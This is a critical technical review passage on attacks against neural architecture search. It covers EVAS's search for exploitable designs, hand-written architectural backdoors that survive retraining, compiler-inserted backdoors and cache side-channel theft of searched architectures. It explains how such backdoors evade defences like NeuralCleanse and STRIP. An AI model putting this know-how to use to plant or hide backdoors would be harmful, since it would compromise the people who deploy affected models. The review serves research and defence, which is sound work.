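Published lists of threats make this danger sound better established than it is. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, describe three ways of planting a backdoor through architecture search:

- altering the reward so that designs suited to a backdoor score higher
- adding building blocks with a dormant trigger to the search space
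- changing the search code so that it inserts a small conditional shortcut into every candidate.

For all three, the survey cites only the preprint and conference versions of one paper by Pang and colleagues, in which the attackers run their own search rather than tamper with someone else's. The survey also mentions an attack called DarkNAS, but that name refers to the same paper. The survey therefore offers no separate demonstration of a backdoor planted through a victim's reward or search space.

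Altering the reward is the attack closest to what researchers have shown. A search follows its scoring rule no matter whose computer it runs on, so an attacker who can edit the rule could reuse one that has already worked elsewhere. But someone with that much access could also replace the finished design, which would be simpler.

Poisoning the search space requires less access, since the attacker might only have to contribute a block to a shared library. The ENAS experiments suggest that a backdoored block could be easier to get selected than a useless one. The controller learns to avoid a useless block because it lowers validation accuracy, but a block that works as a good convolution until a trigger appears would not lower accuracy on validation images, since none of them contain the trigger. A search like DARTS discards the weights, so the trigger would have to work through the block's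 fixed operations and connections. This argument about how such an attack could work has no experimental support.

### Federated search

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server, which combines them. Federated architecture search also uses this process to choose the model's design. The operator cannot inspect the devices' data, and any device could send a malicious update.

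The survey *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020) names two kinds of attack, one that infers a device's private data from its updates and one that adds a backdoor to the shared model or makes it unusable. The defences it lists come from ordinary federated learning and include sending less detailed updates, adding privacy protections and combining updates in ways that limit the influence of outliers. *A Survey on Computationally Efficient Neural Architecture Search* (2022) still counted defence against attacks among the field's open problems and warned that keeping data on the devices may not be enough to protect privacy.

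More recent methods change where an attacker could interfere. In *SuperFedNAS* (2023), the devices jointly train a supernet, and each device can then search it for a suitable smaller network without further training. If a device keeps the weights that the smaller network inherits from the supernet, any corruption in them would remain after the search.

*DeepFedNAS* (2026) ranks candidates with a formula based on the architecture alone, so poisoned data should not directly affect the ranking, but it could still corrupt the shared weights. In *Neural Architecture Search Driven by Locally Guided Diffusion for Personalized Federated Learning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that most methods for tailoring designs to individual devices run the search on the server. Their method runs it on the device for better privacy, which would also reduce the server's control over which design is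 chosen.

No one seems to have published a working attack on the search stage of any federated method. *XFED* (2026) reports that poisoning ordinary federated training already works well regardless of the architecture, so attackers may have little reason to develop an attack on the search itself.

### Searches that use code written by language models

When a language model writes the building blocks, the operator has much more to check. The system by Jeong and colleagues produces up to 160 pieces of new code for a single search. Reading the list of building blocks is the simplest defence against the ENAS attacks, but it is much less practical with that many to check.

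The search has to run a candidate's code to score it, so a malicious module taken from a stranger's source code could, in principle, attack the operator's computer even if the search rejects the design. Running candidates on an isolated machine can reduce that risk, but it would not reveal a dormant trigger in a block that otherwise works well.

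## Using the search to find architectures with a built-in weakness

An attacker can also run their own search, pick a design that is accurate but easy to fool, and publish it for others to train. EVAS, short for "exploitable and vulnerable arch search", appears to be the only published attack that works this way. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded about twice as often against the EVAS design as against a standard hand-designed network, even after retraining on clean data. But the result comes from a single design in a small search space, and the weakness looks more like high susceptibility to evasion than a backdoor.

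### Publishing only the design

Pang, Li and colleagues presented EVAS in *The Dark Side of AutoML* (2023), the final version of Pang and colleagues' preprint *Neural Architectural Backdoors*. The main results are the same in both, but the final version adds checks in an appendix, and some of them weaken the paper's case.

To plant an ordinary backdoor, an attacker usually has to publish a trained model or corrupt the victim's training. With EVAS, the attacker releases only an architecture. The victim trains it from scratch on clean data and can inspect the finished model or filter its inputs. To exploit the weakness, the attacker needs a way to alter the images that reach the model.

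In EVAS, the attacker runs a private search and replaces the usual accuracy score with another. Childress and colleagues write that the attacker adds a malicious reward term to steer the search, but there is no victim's search to tamper with. This matters for defence because EVAS targets people who download the resulting architecture, while integrity checks on the reward, one of the safeguards the survey discusses, protect people who run a search.

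### A separate trigger for each image

Pang and colleagues describe a trigger as a mask *m* and a pattern *p*. The mask sets how much of each pixel to replace, and the pattern supplies the replacement:

$$\tilde{x} = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m$$

Many backdoors use one universal trigger, such as the same small patch on every image. EVAS uses input-specific triggers, so each image gets its own mask and pattern, and a trigger made for one image has little effect on another. The generator that produces them is a pair of small neural networks, one for the mask and one for the pattern. Each network shrinks the image in three stages and then enlarges it again. Going by the published list of layers, each has about 0.7 million weights.

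Pang and colleagues give two reasons for using input-specific triggers instead of universal ones. Existing defences can find universal triggers fairly easily, and an architecture would need a hand-built detector to recognise a universal trigger. With input-specific triggers, most of the attack lies in the generator, which the attacker keeps, and the victim's network only has to respond to the triggers that the generator produces.

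The published settings give no limit on how much of an image a trigger may cover or change, so the success rates cannot be compared with those from the evasion tests in earlier sections, where the attacker could change each pixel by only a few brightness levels.

### The attacker's objective

Let *α* be the architecture and *θ<sub>α</sub>* the weights that clean training gives it. The attacker wants an architecture and a generator *g*, with weights *ϑ*, that make this quantity small:

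$$L_{atk}(\alpha, \vartheta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell\left(f_\alpha(x;\theta_\alpha), y\right) + \lambda\, \ell\left(f_\alpha(g(x;\vartheta);\theta_\alpha), t\right)\right]$$

The first term is the loss on ordinary images, so it is small when the network classifies them accurately. The second is small when the network puts altered images in the attacker's target class *t*. The constant *λ* balances the two. An architecture has "exploitable vulnerability" if some generator can bring the total below a threshold, though Pang and colleagues don't give its value.

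This definition covers any accurate network that a generator can learn to fool, even if the network has no hidden mechanism and its designer had no bad intentions.

Minimising the objective directly would take far too much computing, because each change to the architecture would require training a new network and then a new generator to attack it. EVAS instead uses a score that requires no training.

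### The neural tangent kernel score

The score comes from the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training changes a network's outputs:

$$\Theta(x,\theta) = J J^{\top}, \qquad J = \frac{\partial f(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta}$$

The matrix *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes. Multiplying it by its own transpose shows how a training step aimed at one output would move the others. The eigenvalues of the result measure how quickly gradient descent corrects different patterns of error, and the condition number compares the fastest with the slowest:

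$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda_{max}}{\lambda_{min}}$$

In an idealised, infinitely wide network trained on squared error, the kernel stays constant, so the effect is easy to calculate. If the step size is just large enough to remove the fastest-learned pattern of error in one step, the slowest pattern shrinks by 1/*κ* of its current size per step. With *κ* = 10, it takes about 22 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting size, and with *κ* = 100 it takes about 230. A low condition number therefore means high trainability, which is why some ordinary searches use it to rank designs.

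EVAS applies the same calculation to the generator instead. It treats the generator and the target network as one long network, gives the target random weights, and asks how the final output responds to the generator's weights:

$$\hat{\Theta}(\vartheta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\theta}\left[J_g J_g^{\top}\right], \qquad J_g = \frac{\partial f(g(x;\vartheta);\theta)}{\partial \vartheta}$$

A low condition number now means that a generator could quickly learn to steer the target. The average covers many random values of *θ* because the attacker cannot know the victim's final weights. The score does not include clean accuracy.

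To check the score, Pang and colleagues trained 900 randomly drawn designs and a generator for each. They found that designs with low scores tended to have high attack success rates. They call this relationship strong but don't report a correlation coefficient.

The condition number of the target network itself, the ordinary measure of trainability, had almost no correlation with attack success (Kendall's tau of 0.100). The sign suggests that designs that learn faster are slightly harder to attack. This counts against the explanation in the 2022 comparison of searched and hand-designed networks, which suggested that the condition number might be related to vulnerability.

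Clean accuracy and attack success had a tau of −0.390, so in about 70% of pairs of designs, the more accurate one was harder to attack. An ordinary search for accuracy would therefore tend to avoid the vulnerable designs, at least in this search space and for this attack.

Pang and colleagues explain the trade-off as the result of a backdoored network having to perform two tasks at once. This explanation fits an ordinary backdoor better than their own experiment, in which the network trains only on clean images. They also take the trade-off to mean that a search for attack success alone can find accurate but vulnerable designs. If anything, a negative correlation suggests that such a search would usually find somewhat less accurate designs, although EVAS did find an exception.

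### The evolutionary search

The search uses the NATS-Bench space of four-node cells and starts with a pool of 50 random designs. At each step, it draws 10 of them, copies the one with the lowest condition number, replaces an operation in the copy at random, and puts the copy in the pool in place of the oldest design. After 4,000 steps, it returns the design with the best score.

The design Pang and colleagues used in their evaluation has convolutions on five connections and a skip connection from the cell's input to its output. It has no pooling, and its longest path passes through all four nodes, the most this cell allows. Someone following the earlier advice to prefer deep cells with few skip connections would have no reason to reject it.

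### Attack success before and after retraining

The table compares the EVAS design with the hand-designed ResNet18 and two random designs from the same search space. In the "attacker's model" column, the victim uses the attacker's trained network unchanged. For fine-tuning, the victim trains that network further on clean data. For retraining, the victim starts again from new random weights. The generator stays fixed throughout.

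| Dataset | Design | Clean accuracy | Success, attacker's model | Success after fine-tuning | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | EVAS | 94.3% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 96.1% | 59.7% | 53.9% | 31.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random I | 91.9% | 53.2% | 45.8% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random II | 92.1% | 47.0% | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | EVAS | 71.5% | 61.0% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
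| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 78.1% | 53.5% | 50.4% | 44.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random I | 67.1% | 42.4% | 38.9% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random II | 67.2% | 47.2% | 25.4% | 39.2% |

The clean accuracies are for the attacker's model, and retraining barely changes them.

Only the last column matches the attack Pang and colleagues describe, in which the victim receives just an architecture. The headline figure of 81.5% applies to a victim who also accepts the attacker's weights and is therefore open to much simpler attacks. After retraining, the attack still succeeds 33 percentage points more often against the EVAS design than against ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, but only 5 points more often on CIFAR-100.

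Pang and colleagues also tested the attack on a third dataset, ImageNet16, made of ImageNet pictures shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. The attack succeeded 55.8% of the time against the EVAS design and 42.3% against ResNet18. These figures are for the attacker's own models, and the paper reports no retraining test on this dataset.

"The Dark Side of AutoML: Towards Architectural Backdoor Search" argues that a weakness in the architecture survives retraining better than one in the weights. The comparison with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 supports this, but the other comparisons mostly don't. After retraining, the attack's success rate on the EVAS design fell by 11.5 points on CIFAR-100, more than on any of the other three networks. On CIFAR-10 it fell by 16.9 points, more than on either random design. The success rate on the EVAS design usually remains higher after retraining because it started higher.

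The retraining test also favors the attacker because the attacker trained the generator on the same dataset that the victim uses. A real victim would probably have different images. Pang and colleagues found the design vulnerable on all three datasets, but they trained a new generator for each one.

The EVAS design would also do little to attract users, because ResNet18 is freely available and more accurate on all three datasets, by 6.6 points on CIFAR-100. But the design's 94.3% on CIFAR-10 is close to the 94.65% that Jung and colleagues reached in the same search space when they searched for accuracy, so the weakness may reduce accuracy only slightly in that space. An attacker would need to find a similar design in a space whose best designs people want to use.

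### Adding a little poison

In a further test, the attacker could also add a few images with triggers to the victim's fine-tuning data. When these made up 0.01% of the data, the attack success rate rose to around 100% and clean accuracy hardly changed. If the victim fine-tuned on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 0.01% would be five images.

This striking result is weak evidence about the architecture, because Pang and colleagues show it only for the EVAS design. The same poison might work just as well on ResNet18. Using poison also removes the main attraction of EVAS, which is that the attacker never has to touch the victim's data.

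### Three defences

Two of the defences that Pang and colleagues tried are designed to detect universal triggers, a different kind from those EVAS uses. For each class, NeuralCleanse searches for the smallest single change that would move images from other classes into it. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor, and the method flags any class with an anomaly score above 2. The target classes of the EVAS models scored between 0.62 and 0.90. STRIP blends an incoming image with a clean one and checks whether the prediction stays confident, as it would if a universal trigger dominated the blend. It distinguished altered images from clean ones no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49 to 0.51.

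Both defences assume that one trigger works on many images, but each EVAS trigger is specific to one input. The appendix confirms that this is why EVAS evades them, because the same kind of attack on ResNet18 and the two random designs also evaded both defences. Pang and colleagues conclude that input-specific triggers are the main reason, so the architecture contributes little to the evasion.

The NeuralCleanse test has a further problem. A ResNet18 trained only on clean data contains no planted trigger, so a clean result is correct for that model and may also be correct for the EVAS model.

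The third defence, Fine-Pruning, removes neurons that are rarely active and then fine-tunes the network on clean data. It depends less on universal triggers, but it didn't help much. On CIFAR-10, attack success against the EVAS model fell from 81.5% to 72.6%. Fine-tuning alone lowered it to 74.4%, so pruning added little.

Pang and colleagues say that Fine-Pruning affects their EVAS model even less than it affects ResNet18. That holds on CIFAR-100, where attack success fell by 6 points for the EVAS model and 15 for ResNet18. But on CIFAR-10, it fell by about 9 points for both, and on ImageNet16 it fell by 23 points for the EVAS model and 15 for ResNet18.

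They did not test a defence built for input-specific triggers. They also did not try adversarial training, which is the standard protection against evasion and the obvious remedy if this attack is a form of evasion.

### A backdoor or a susceptible network

The ResNet18 result is the strongest reason to doubt the word "backdoor". Nobody built a weakness into ResNet18, and it had trained only on clean images, yet the generator could make it predict the attacker's chosen class 59.7% of the time. A network unaffected by the triggers would put at most about 10% of CIFAR-10 images in that class. This was an evasion attack, in which a trained generator produced the kind of perturbations that projected gradient descent computes step by step. The same procedure succeeded more often against the EVAS design.

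An attack that still works after retraining does not prove that the weakness is built into the architecture, because evasion attacks often transfer between networks. In the 2022 comparison, the same altered images could fool several networks. Here, a generator trained to fool one ResNet18 still succeeded 31.2% of the time against another ResNet18 with entirely new weights.

A backdoor normally gives its owner access that others lack. But with EVAS, anyone who downloads the architecture can train a copy and then train a generator to attack it. The attacker's only private knowledge is that the design is unusually weak, and others could discover that by testing it.

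That knowledge still has some value to the attacker, who chooses the weakness before the victim has trained anything and can prepare a generator that works fairly often against unseen weights. The name of the attack matters for defence, though not to the person whose model misclassifies an image. Looking for a planted component in this design would be futile, but testing and training against strong evasion attacks might well help.

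No one seems to have looked up the EVAS cell in Jung and colleagues' measurements of how well each design in this space resists ordinary evasion attacks. Doing so would show how general the weakness is without training anything. If the cell ranks among the weakest there too, it is a fragile network in general. If it ranks near the middle, it is particularly weak against generated triggers, which strengthens the case for calling it a backdoor.

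### One design from a small space

Pang and colleagues base nearly their whole evaluation on one sample design. They do not report how many times they ran the search, how often it found a design as vulnerable as this one, or how much the results vary between training runs. The attack may work reliably, but one success is not enough evidence to conclude that it does.

The search space is also tiny, with only 15,625 designs. A run of EVAS scores 4,050 designs, counting repeats, equivalent to over a quarter of the space. An attacker could skip the evolutionary search and score every design. In a far larger space, such as the one DARTS uses, an attacker would have many more chances to find a weak design and would depend much more on the score being accurate.

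In the published results, the score is a useful but not a strong predictor of attack success. Pang and colleagues tried every combination of operations on two connections of the EVAS cell and reported the score and attack success rate of all 25 resulting designs. The EVAS design had the lowest score, 3.48, and the highest success rate, but the design with the next lowest score, 3.68, had a success rate of only 46.8%. Kendall's tau, calculated from the figures for all 25 designs, is about −0.37, which means the score ranks about 68 of every 100 pairs correctly. These designs are all close relatives, so the score may be more accurate across the whole search space. Anyone using it as a screening test would face the same imprecision.

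### The "shortcut" explanation

Pang and colleagues suggest that particular combinations of 1-by-1 and 3-by-3 convolutions create "shortcuts" in the architecture that recognise trigger patterns. Their evidence is a table of 32 designs, which keep the skip connection in place and cover every way of assigning the two kinds of convolution to the five connections that use convolutions.

Attack success across the 32 designs ranges from 48.5% to 87.1% and averages 60%, almost the same as for ResNet18. Only two designs exceed 70%. Clean accuracy stays between 91.7% and 94.7%, so the 32 designs are also better controls than the two random ones. The EVAS design's attack success stands out even among similarly accurate networks with the same wiring.

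The next table starts from the most vulnerable of the 32 and changes one operation at a time. Node 1 is the cell's input, and node 4 is its output.

| Connection changed | Change | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Node 1 to node 2 | 3-by-3 to 1-by-1 | 52.6% | 92.8% |
| Node 1 to node 3 | 1-by-1 to 3-by-3 | 59.9% | 94.2% |
| Node 2 to node 3 | 1-by-1 to 3-by-3 | 57.2% | 94.4% |
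| Node 2 to node 4 | 1-by-1 to 3-by-3 | 48.5% | 94.1% |
| Node 3 to node 4 | 3-by-3 to 1-by-1 | 54.0% | 93.5% |

Any single change lowers the attack's success rate by at least 27 points. This suggests that the exact combination matters, but it fits poorly with the idea of a shortcut, because a route along one or two connections should still work after changes elsewhere in the cell. The second most vulnerable design, at 79.7%, has 3-by-3 convolutions on both connections into node 3. Making only one of those changes brings the success rate below 60%, while making both keeps it much closer to the original.

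The three changes from a 1-by-1 to a 3-by-3 convolution are the most informative. A 3-by-3 convolution can do everything a 1-by-1 can if training sets its outer eight weights to zero, so the larger filter cannot remove a route that existed before. Yet these changes lowered attack success by 27 to 39 points. The weakness must therefore depend on what this combination tends to learn during training, rather than on a mechanism fixed in the wiring. Pang and colleagues call the shortcut a hypothesis and leave its causes to later work.

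Measurement noise makes these results harder to interpret. The 32 designs must include the EVAS design, but none of them has its published success rate of 81.5%. The one at 87.1% has the same clean accuracy, 94.26%, so it is probably the same design measured again. If so, two measurements of one design differ by about 5.5 points. The drops in the table are much larger than that, but the 5-point lead over ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 after retraining is about the same size, so it could be noise.

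The usual visual explanations would not reveal the weakness either. Pang and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that influenced each network's decisions on clean images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the EVAS design's maps overlapped with the random designs' maps by 0.60 to 0.61, nearly as much as the random designs' maps overlapped with each other (0.64).

### Later work

No replication of EVAS, or version for a larger search space, seems to have appeared by October 2026. Stony Brook University's publication record for *The Dark Side of AutoML* showed three Scopus citations in August 2026. That count misses preprints, but it suggests that few researchers have built on the attack, even though Pang and colleagues released their code.

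Most related work is about backdoors that someone writes into a design by hand. The best-known example is *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2023), from the same period as EVAS. It mentions architecture search because automatically found designs can be hard to interpret, which gives an attacker somewhere to hide a malicious part. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024) list people who use architecture search as possible victims, arguing that nobody can examine every design that goes into a search. But they add their backdoor to a ResNet-18 by hand and don't describe a search that selects it.

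## Backdoors written by hand into a published architecture

EVAS searches for a design that is already weak. An attacker who can edit an architecture's code can more reliably create a backdoor by writing a trigger detector into it. The best of these hand-written backdoors worked every time in published tests, even though the network was trained on clean data. The attack doesn't need architecture search, and researchers have mostly shown it on hand-designed networks. It is relevant to search because a searched design may be a good place to hide such a detector.

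### What the backdoor needs

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, by Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, introduced the attack. The attacker adds a few operations with no trainable weights to an ordinary network. On normal images, these operations output values close to zero, so the network behaves as usual. When the trigger appears, they output a value large enough to overwhelm the network's own signals and corrupt the prediction.

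For the backdoor to work after retraining, the detector has to read the image directly and its signal has to reach the output. The attacker cannot predict what values deeper in the network will represent, because two training runs on the same data can put the same filter in different places. The signal may pass through some trained layers, as it does in the paper's main design, but only if the detector rarely fires by mistake. If it fires often during training, the network can learn a function that matches the signal and subtract it.

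The detector must also work without trained weights, since the victim will replace all of them.

A third requirement applies only if the attacker wants to choose which wrong answer the model gives. Before training, the last layer of an ordinary classifier treats every class alike, so the attacker cannot know which class the disturbance will favour. To target one class, the attacker must design the last layer to treat that class's output differently from the rest. Bober-Irizar and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, and after retraining their attack produced the chosen class 100% of the time, whichever class they picked. Most of their tests use the untargeted version because an unusual output layer is easier to notice.

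### What remained after retraining

The experiments used a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard as the trigger and compared the architectural backdoor with two that lie in the weights. BadNets poisons the training images so that the network learns to respond to the trigger. The "handcrafted" attack edits the weights of a trained network. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results when the victim uses the attacker's trained model unchanged.

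| Backdoor | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

With ten classes, 10% is no better than guessing. The architectural backdoor therefore has no real advantage over BadNets here. Each row is also the best of 50 training runs, and an attacker can choose the best run only when supplying the trained model.

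In one test of whether backdoors survive further training, the attacker supplied a network trained on German traffic signs and the victim fine-tuned it on a smaller set of Belgian ones. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data and the BadNets backdoor faded gradually, but the architectural backdoor kept working.

In the hardest test, the victim discarded the weights and trained the design from scratch to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. The two weight backdoors then had no effect because the weights that held them no longer existed, so this part of the comparison is only a sanity check. The architectural backdoor still cut accuracy to the level of guessing, roughly an eighth of its normal value. It also survived on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs. The researchers trained each network 50 times.

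In one example from the face test, the network labelled every triggered face as Will Smith. An untargeted attack can therefore still put all triggered inputs into one class, though the attacker does not know in advance which one.

This first design modestly reduced clean accuracy on the faces. In that example, the backdoored network assigned 37% confidence to the correct name for one face without the trigger, compared with 91% for a network with no backdoor. A victim who had trained a clean version of the same network might notice the difference, but most would have nothing to compare it with.

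### Detectors that give the same answer whatever the weights

In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (2024), Langford, Shumailov and colleagues tried to fix the first design. Four of the five authors had also worked on the earlier paper. They write that the original backdoor fired only some of the time, that training could disable it, and that it could recognise only a checkerboard. They also call it untargeted, which is true of the main version but ignores the targeted test on CIFAR-10.

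Their detectors use fixed yes-or-no logic. The attacker can choose almost any trigger, and the detector's answer to a given image does not depend on the weights. They classify such backdoors by three features:

- how the design recognises the trigger, using either operations alone or constants stored in the design
- how the signal travels, which may be along a separate path, through the network's own layers, or in and out of those layers with several partial detectors
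- whether the attack is targeted or untargeted.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 types. The researchers built all twelve into ResNet18 and trained the networks on CIFAR-10. Every type succeeded 100% of the time and caused no loss of clean accuracy. A backdoored network and a clean one started from the same random numbers finished training with weights identical to the last bit. The trigger never occurs in clean training data, so the extra logic does nothing during training, and a test of clean accuracy cannot reveal it.

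Running time and code length could reveal some versions. Eleven of the twelve took between 3.5% and 8% longer to run than the clean network, which few people would notice, but the twelfth took about 115 times as long. Ten versions added between 6 and 22 lines of code, and two added more than 100. The paper's table gives median increases of 5.7% in running time and 12 lines of code, which are better to cite than the 5.4% and 9 lines in its text.

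The two longest versions are the targeted ones that send their signal through the network's own layers. Their signal has to resemble something the trained layers would classify as the target class, which is harder with more complex datasets.

### Why retraining cannot remove them

The claim that these backdoors survive any amount of retraining depends on a short argument. Suppose the attacker multiplies the network's output *f(x)* by a factor that a detector *d* controls:

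$$f^*(x) = f(x)\,\bigl(1 - d(x)\bigr)$$

On ordinary images, *d* is 0 and the output is unchanged. When the trigger is present, *d* is 1 and the output is zero for every class, whatever the weights inside *f*. Training on images that contain the trigger would not remove the backdoor, because the output for those images does not depend on the weights and the gradient is therefore zero.

The argument is sound, but it covers less than "survives any retraining" might suggest. This version outputs zero for every class, which gives no answer, so the attacker cannot choose the result. The backdoor also works only if the victim keeps the added operations and the trigger reaches the detector intact. The twelve-way test used only CIFAR-10, so for new datasets the claim depends mainly on the argument.

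The same property lets an attacker add a backdoor to a network that someone else has already trained. Langford and colleagues did this with a ResNet18 that was 92.96% accurate. Adding an exact detector did not reduce its accuracy, and adding the least precise one they tried reduced it by 2.2 percentage points. In their example, a company downloads a model to read number plates on a private road. A driver who wants to avoid being recorded has uploaded a version that misreads any plate with a certain sticker beside it.

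A trigger can be invisible. Ma and colleagues used one that changes each pixel by at most one brightness level. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81% to 73% when they added it to the images of one class, and to 41% when they added it to five classes. Each class is a tenth of the test set, so the network misclassified nearly every triggered image. However, they added the backdoor to trained networks and did not test it after retraining. A common preprocessing step can also destroy such a faint trigger, and their workaround failed on the simpler datasets they tried.

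### A compiler can change the design later

Before deployment, a compiler usually converts a trained network into instructions for a particular chip, and this step can add a backdoor even if the architecture is clean. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed this in *ImpNet* by altering a compiler to insert one. The attack succeeded 100% of the time and did not affect clean inputs. The training data and architecture contained no trace of the backdoor, because it did not exist until compilation.

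In a compiled language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, and the whole program is several times longer than that function. Clifford and colleagues consider the backdoor impractical to find from the compiled program alone unless the inspector already knows the attack. They conclude that users need provenance for every stage, including the compiler.

The attacker must control the compiler or supply a precompiled model, and the attack would work equally well on a hand-designed network. For architecture search, this means a record of how the search ran does not prove that the deployed network is the one the search chose.

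### Whether searched designs hide backdoors better

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* first made the claim, in a footnote to its 2022 preprint, that a backdoor is much harder to find by eye in an irregular, searched design. In the 2023 version, the claim is in the main text.

Langford and colleagues add that searches for networks that run fast on particular hardware tend to produce odd combinations of parts and unexplained numbers. Their example is public code for MobileNetV3, a compact image network, where a table of bare numbers defines most of the design. They expect people to ignore warnings about such numbers as long as legitimate networks are full of them. They also note that an attacker could rewrite a hand-designed network to look like a searched one, relying on the reputation of architecture search without running a search.

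Childress and colleagues repeat the claim. Since the two earlier papers share four authors, this is largely one group's argument, and nobody seems to have tested it. A fair test would be to put the same backdoor into a searched and a hand-designed network of similar size and have reviewers look for it. The closest evidence comes from a small user study by Langford and colleagues, in which participants found the backdoor in EfficientNetV2, a product of architecture search, four times out of five. That was the highest detection rate among the six backdoored networks, but each had a different backdoor, so the result is weak evidence either way.

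The argument looks weak for cell-based designs. A reviewer can check each of the eight operations in a DARTS cell against the published list, and the fixed template doesn't allow a link from the original image to a late layer. An odd branch might therefore be easier to spot in such a design than in a hand-designed network with no template. The argument is more convincing for networks with random wiring and for searches that use code written by language models, because the reviewer has no short list to check them against.

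Public designs also vary for innocent reasons, whether or not a search produced them. Langford and colleagues note that the ResNet18 in a popular code library differs from the one in the original paper. Someone who downloads a familiar network may therefore see an unexpected line of code and assume it is harmless.

### A search for fixed triggers that failed

Bober-Irizar and colleagues also tried to make DARTS find a backdoor. They changed its objective to reward designs that did worse on triggered images than on clean ones, and ran it on handwritten digits. The search found designs with a gap between the two, but the gap was too small to make much difference to the predictions, and fine-tuning removed it within a few epochs. The only backdoors that lasted responded to impossible images, such as ones with negative pixel values.

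They blame the search space, which lacks the connections needed to build a detector. EVAS avoided this problem because its input-specific triggers need no detector. Langford and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite EVAS as proof that a search can find "such backdoors". No one has published a search that produced a working detector for a fixed trigger.

The table compares EVAS with the two kinds of hand-written backdoor.

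| | EVAS | First hand-written design | Designs by Langford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker inserts | Nothing extra, only an unusually weak combination of standard operations | A fixed detector and a branch from the image to a late layer | Fixed logic that recognises a chosen trigger |
| What the attacker must control | The published design and the images that reach the model | The published code and the images that reach the model | The same |
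| How reliably it fires | 64.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 after retraining | Accuracy falls to guessing, and the targeted version hits its class 100% of the time | 100% of the time for all twelve types |
| What survives retraining | A weaker form of the vulnerability, down from 81.5% | The detector, though training can sometimes learn to cancel it | The detector and its effect, whatever the weights |
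| What an inspector could see | Nothing out of place | An extra branch that bypasses trained layers | Extra fixed operations, sometimes spread through the network |

How the victim copies the design matters as much as these differences. A victim who downloads and runs the published code also gets any detector hidden in it. Rebuilding a cell from its description, using one's own standard operations, leaves out the detector but reproduces the EVAS weakness exactly. Rebuilding is easy for a cell with a few connections and much harder for a large network whose published code is its only full description.

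## Theft of searched architectures

The attacks described so far harm people who use a searched architecture. Whoever paid for the search risks having the result copied. In laboratory tests, researchers have recovered searched architectures by observing a computer while it ran them. This reveals the architecture itself, whereas copying a model's behaviour through queries yields only a model that gives similar answers.

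### How a shared computer leaks a design

A processor keeps recently used code and data in a cache, a small, fast memory that several programs may share. In an attack called Flush+Reload, a spy program removes a piece of shared library code from the cache, waits briefly, and times how long the code takes to load again. A fast load means another program used that code during the wait. Repeating this gives the attacker a record of which functions the victim's program called and when, without access to its private memory.

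Different layers leave different patterns in the trace. Deep learning software usually turns a convolution into matrix multiplications, and larger matrices take longer to multiply. A separable convolution filters each channel of its input separately before mixing them, so it produces a run of short multiplications that reveals the number of channels. Skip connections and pooling need no matrix multiplication, so an attacker who monitors only multiplications has to infer these operations from the gaps between them.

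A searched cell is in some ways easier to recover than an arbitrary design, because its operations come from a short list and the network repeats the cell many times, which lets an attacker compare the copies and correct mistakes. But searched cells also use operations that older attacks could not identify, and because the cells branch, the order of the calculations does not reveal how the operations connect. By contrast, a familiar hand-designed family such as ResNet gives the attacker a template to fill in. Nobody seems to have compared searched and hand-designed networks under the same conditions, so it is unclear which are easier to steal.

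### Two designs recovered without error

An early paper, *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), used cache traces to recover eight design attributes across 13 architectures. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020), some of whom had worked on that paper, then tried to reconstruct complete designs in *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time*. They recovered without error the wiring and layer sizes of ProxylessNAS-CPU, an image classifier found by architecture search. They did the same for the hand-designed pre-processing stage of MalConv, a malware detector that reads raw program files.

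The attack needs a trace of only one run. Hong and colleagues listed the designs that could have produced the trace, then ruled out those whose layer sizes did not fit the measurements. For MalConv, this reduced 20 candidates to one.

ProxylessNAS-CPU had far too many possible designs for this approach, so the researchers first looked for recurring sequences of up to nine operations and treated these as building blocks. That left 180,224 candidates, and the measurements again ruled out all but one. For example, the trace of one layer showed 143 multiplications. Channel counts are usually even, so the true number was probably 142 or 144, and it turned out to be 144.

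The repetition in the searched network therefore made the attack feasible, but the attacker also had to know the search space, which wasn't necessary for MalConv. The MalConv result shows that this kind of theft does not depend on architecture search. The MalConv attack also targeted a real security application, though it did not recover the trained weights, and MalConv's designers had already published the design in 2018.

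Hong and colleagues compare the 12 CPU hours they took to reconstruct ProxylessNAS with 40,000 GPU hours for a search from scratch. This overstates the computation a thief saves, because the 40,000 hours are for NASNet, and the reported search for ProxylessNAS took 200 GPU hours. Hong and colleagues include the NASNet search on the grounds that ProxylessNAS starts from a backbone such as NASNet, but elsewhere in the paper they say it starts from MobileNetV2.

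### NASPY and its error rates

In *NASPY*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2022) criticised the earlier attack for requiring the attacker and victim to use exactly the same version of the deep learning software. They also thought the searched architecture it targeted was too small and simple to represent current methods. Their attack monitors the lower-level matrix multiplication library, which different deep learning programs can share.

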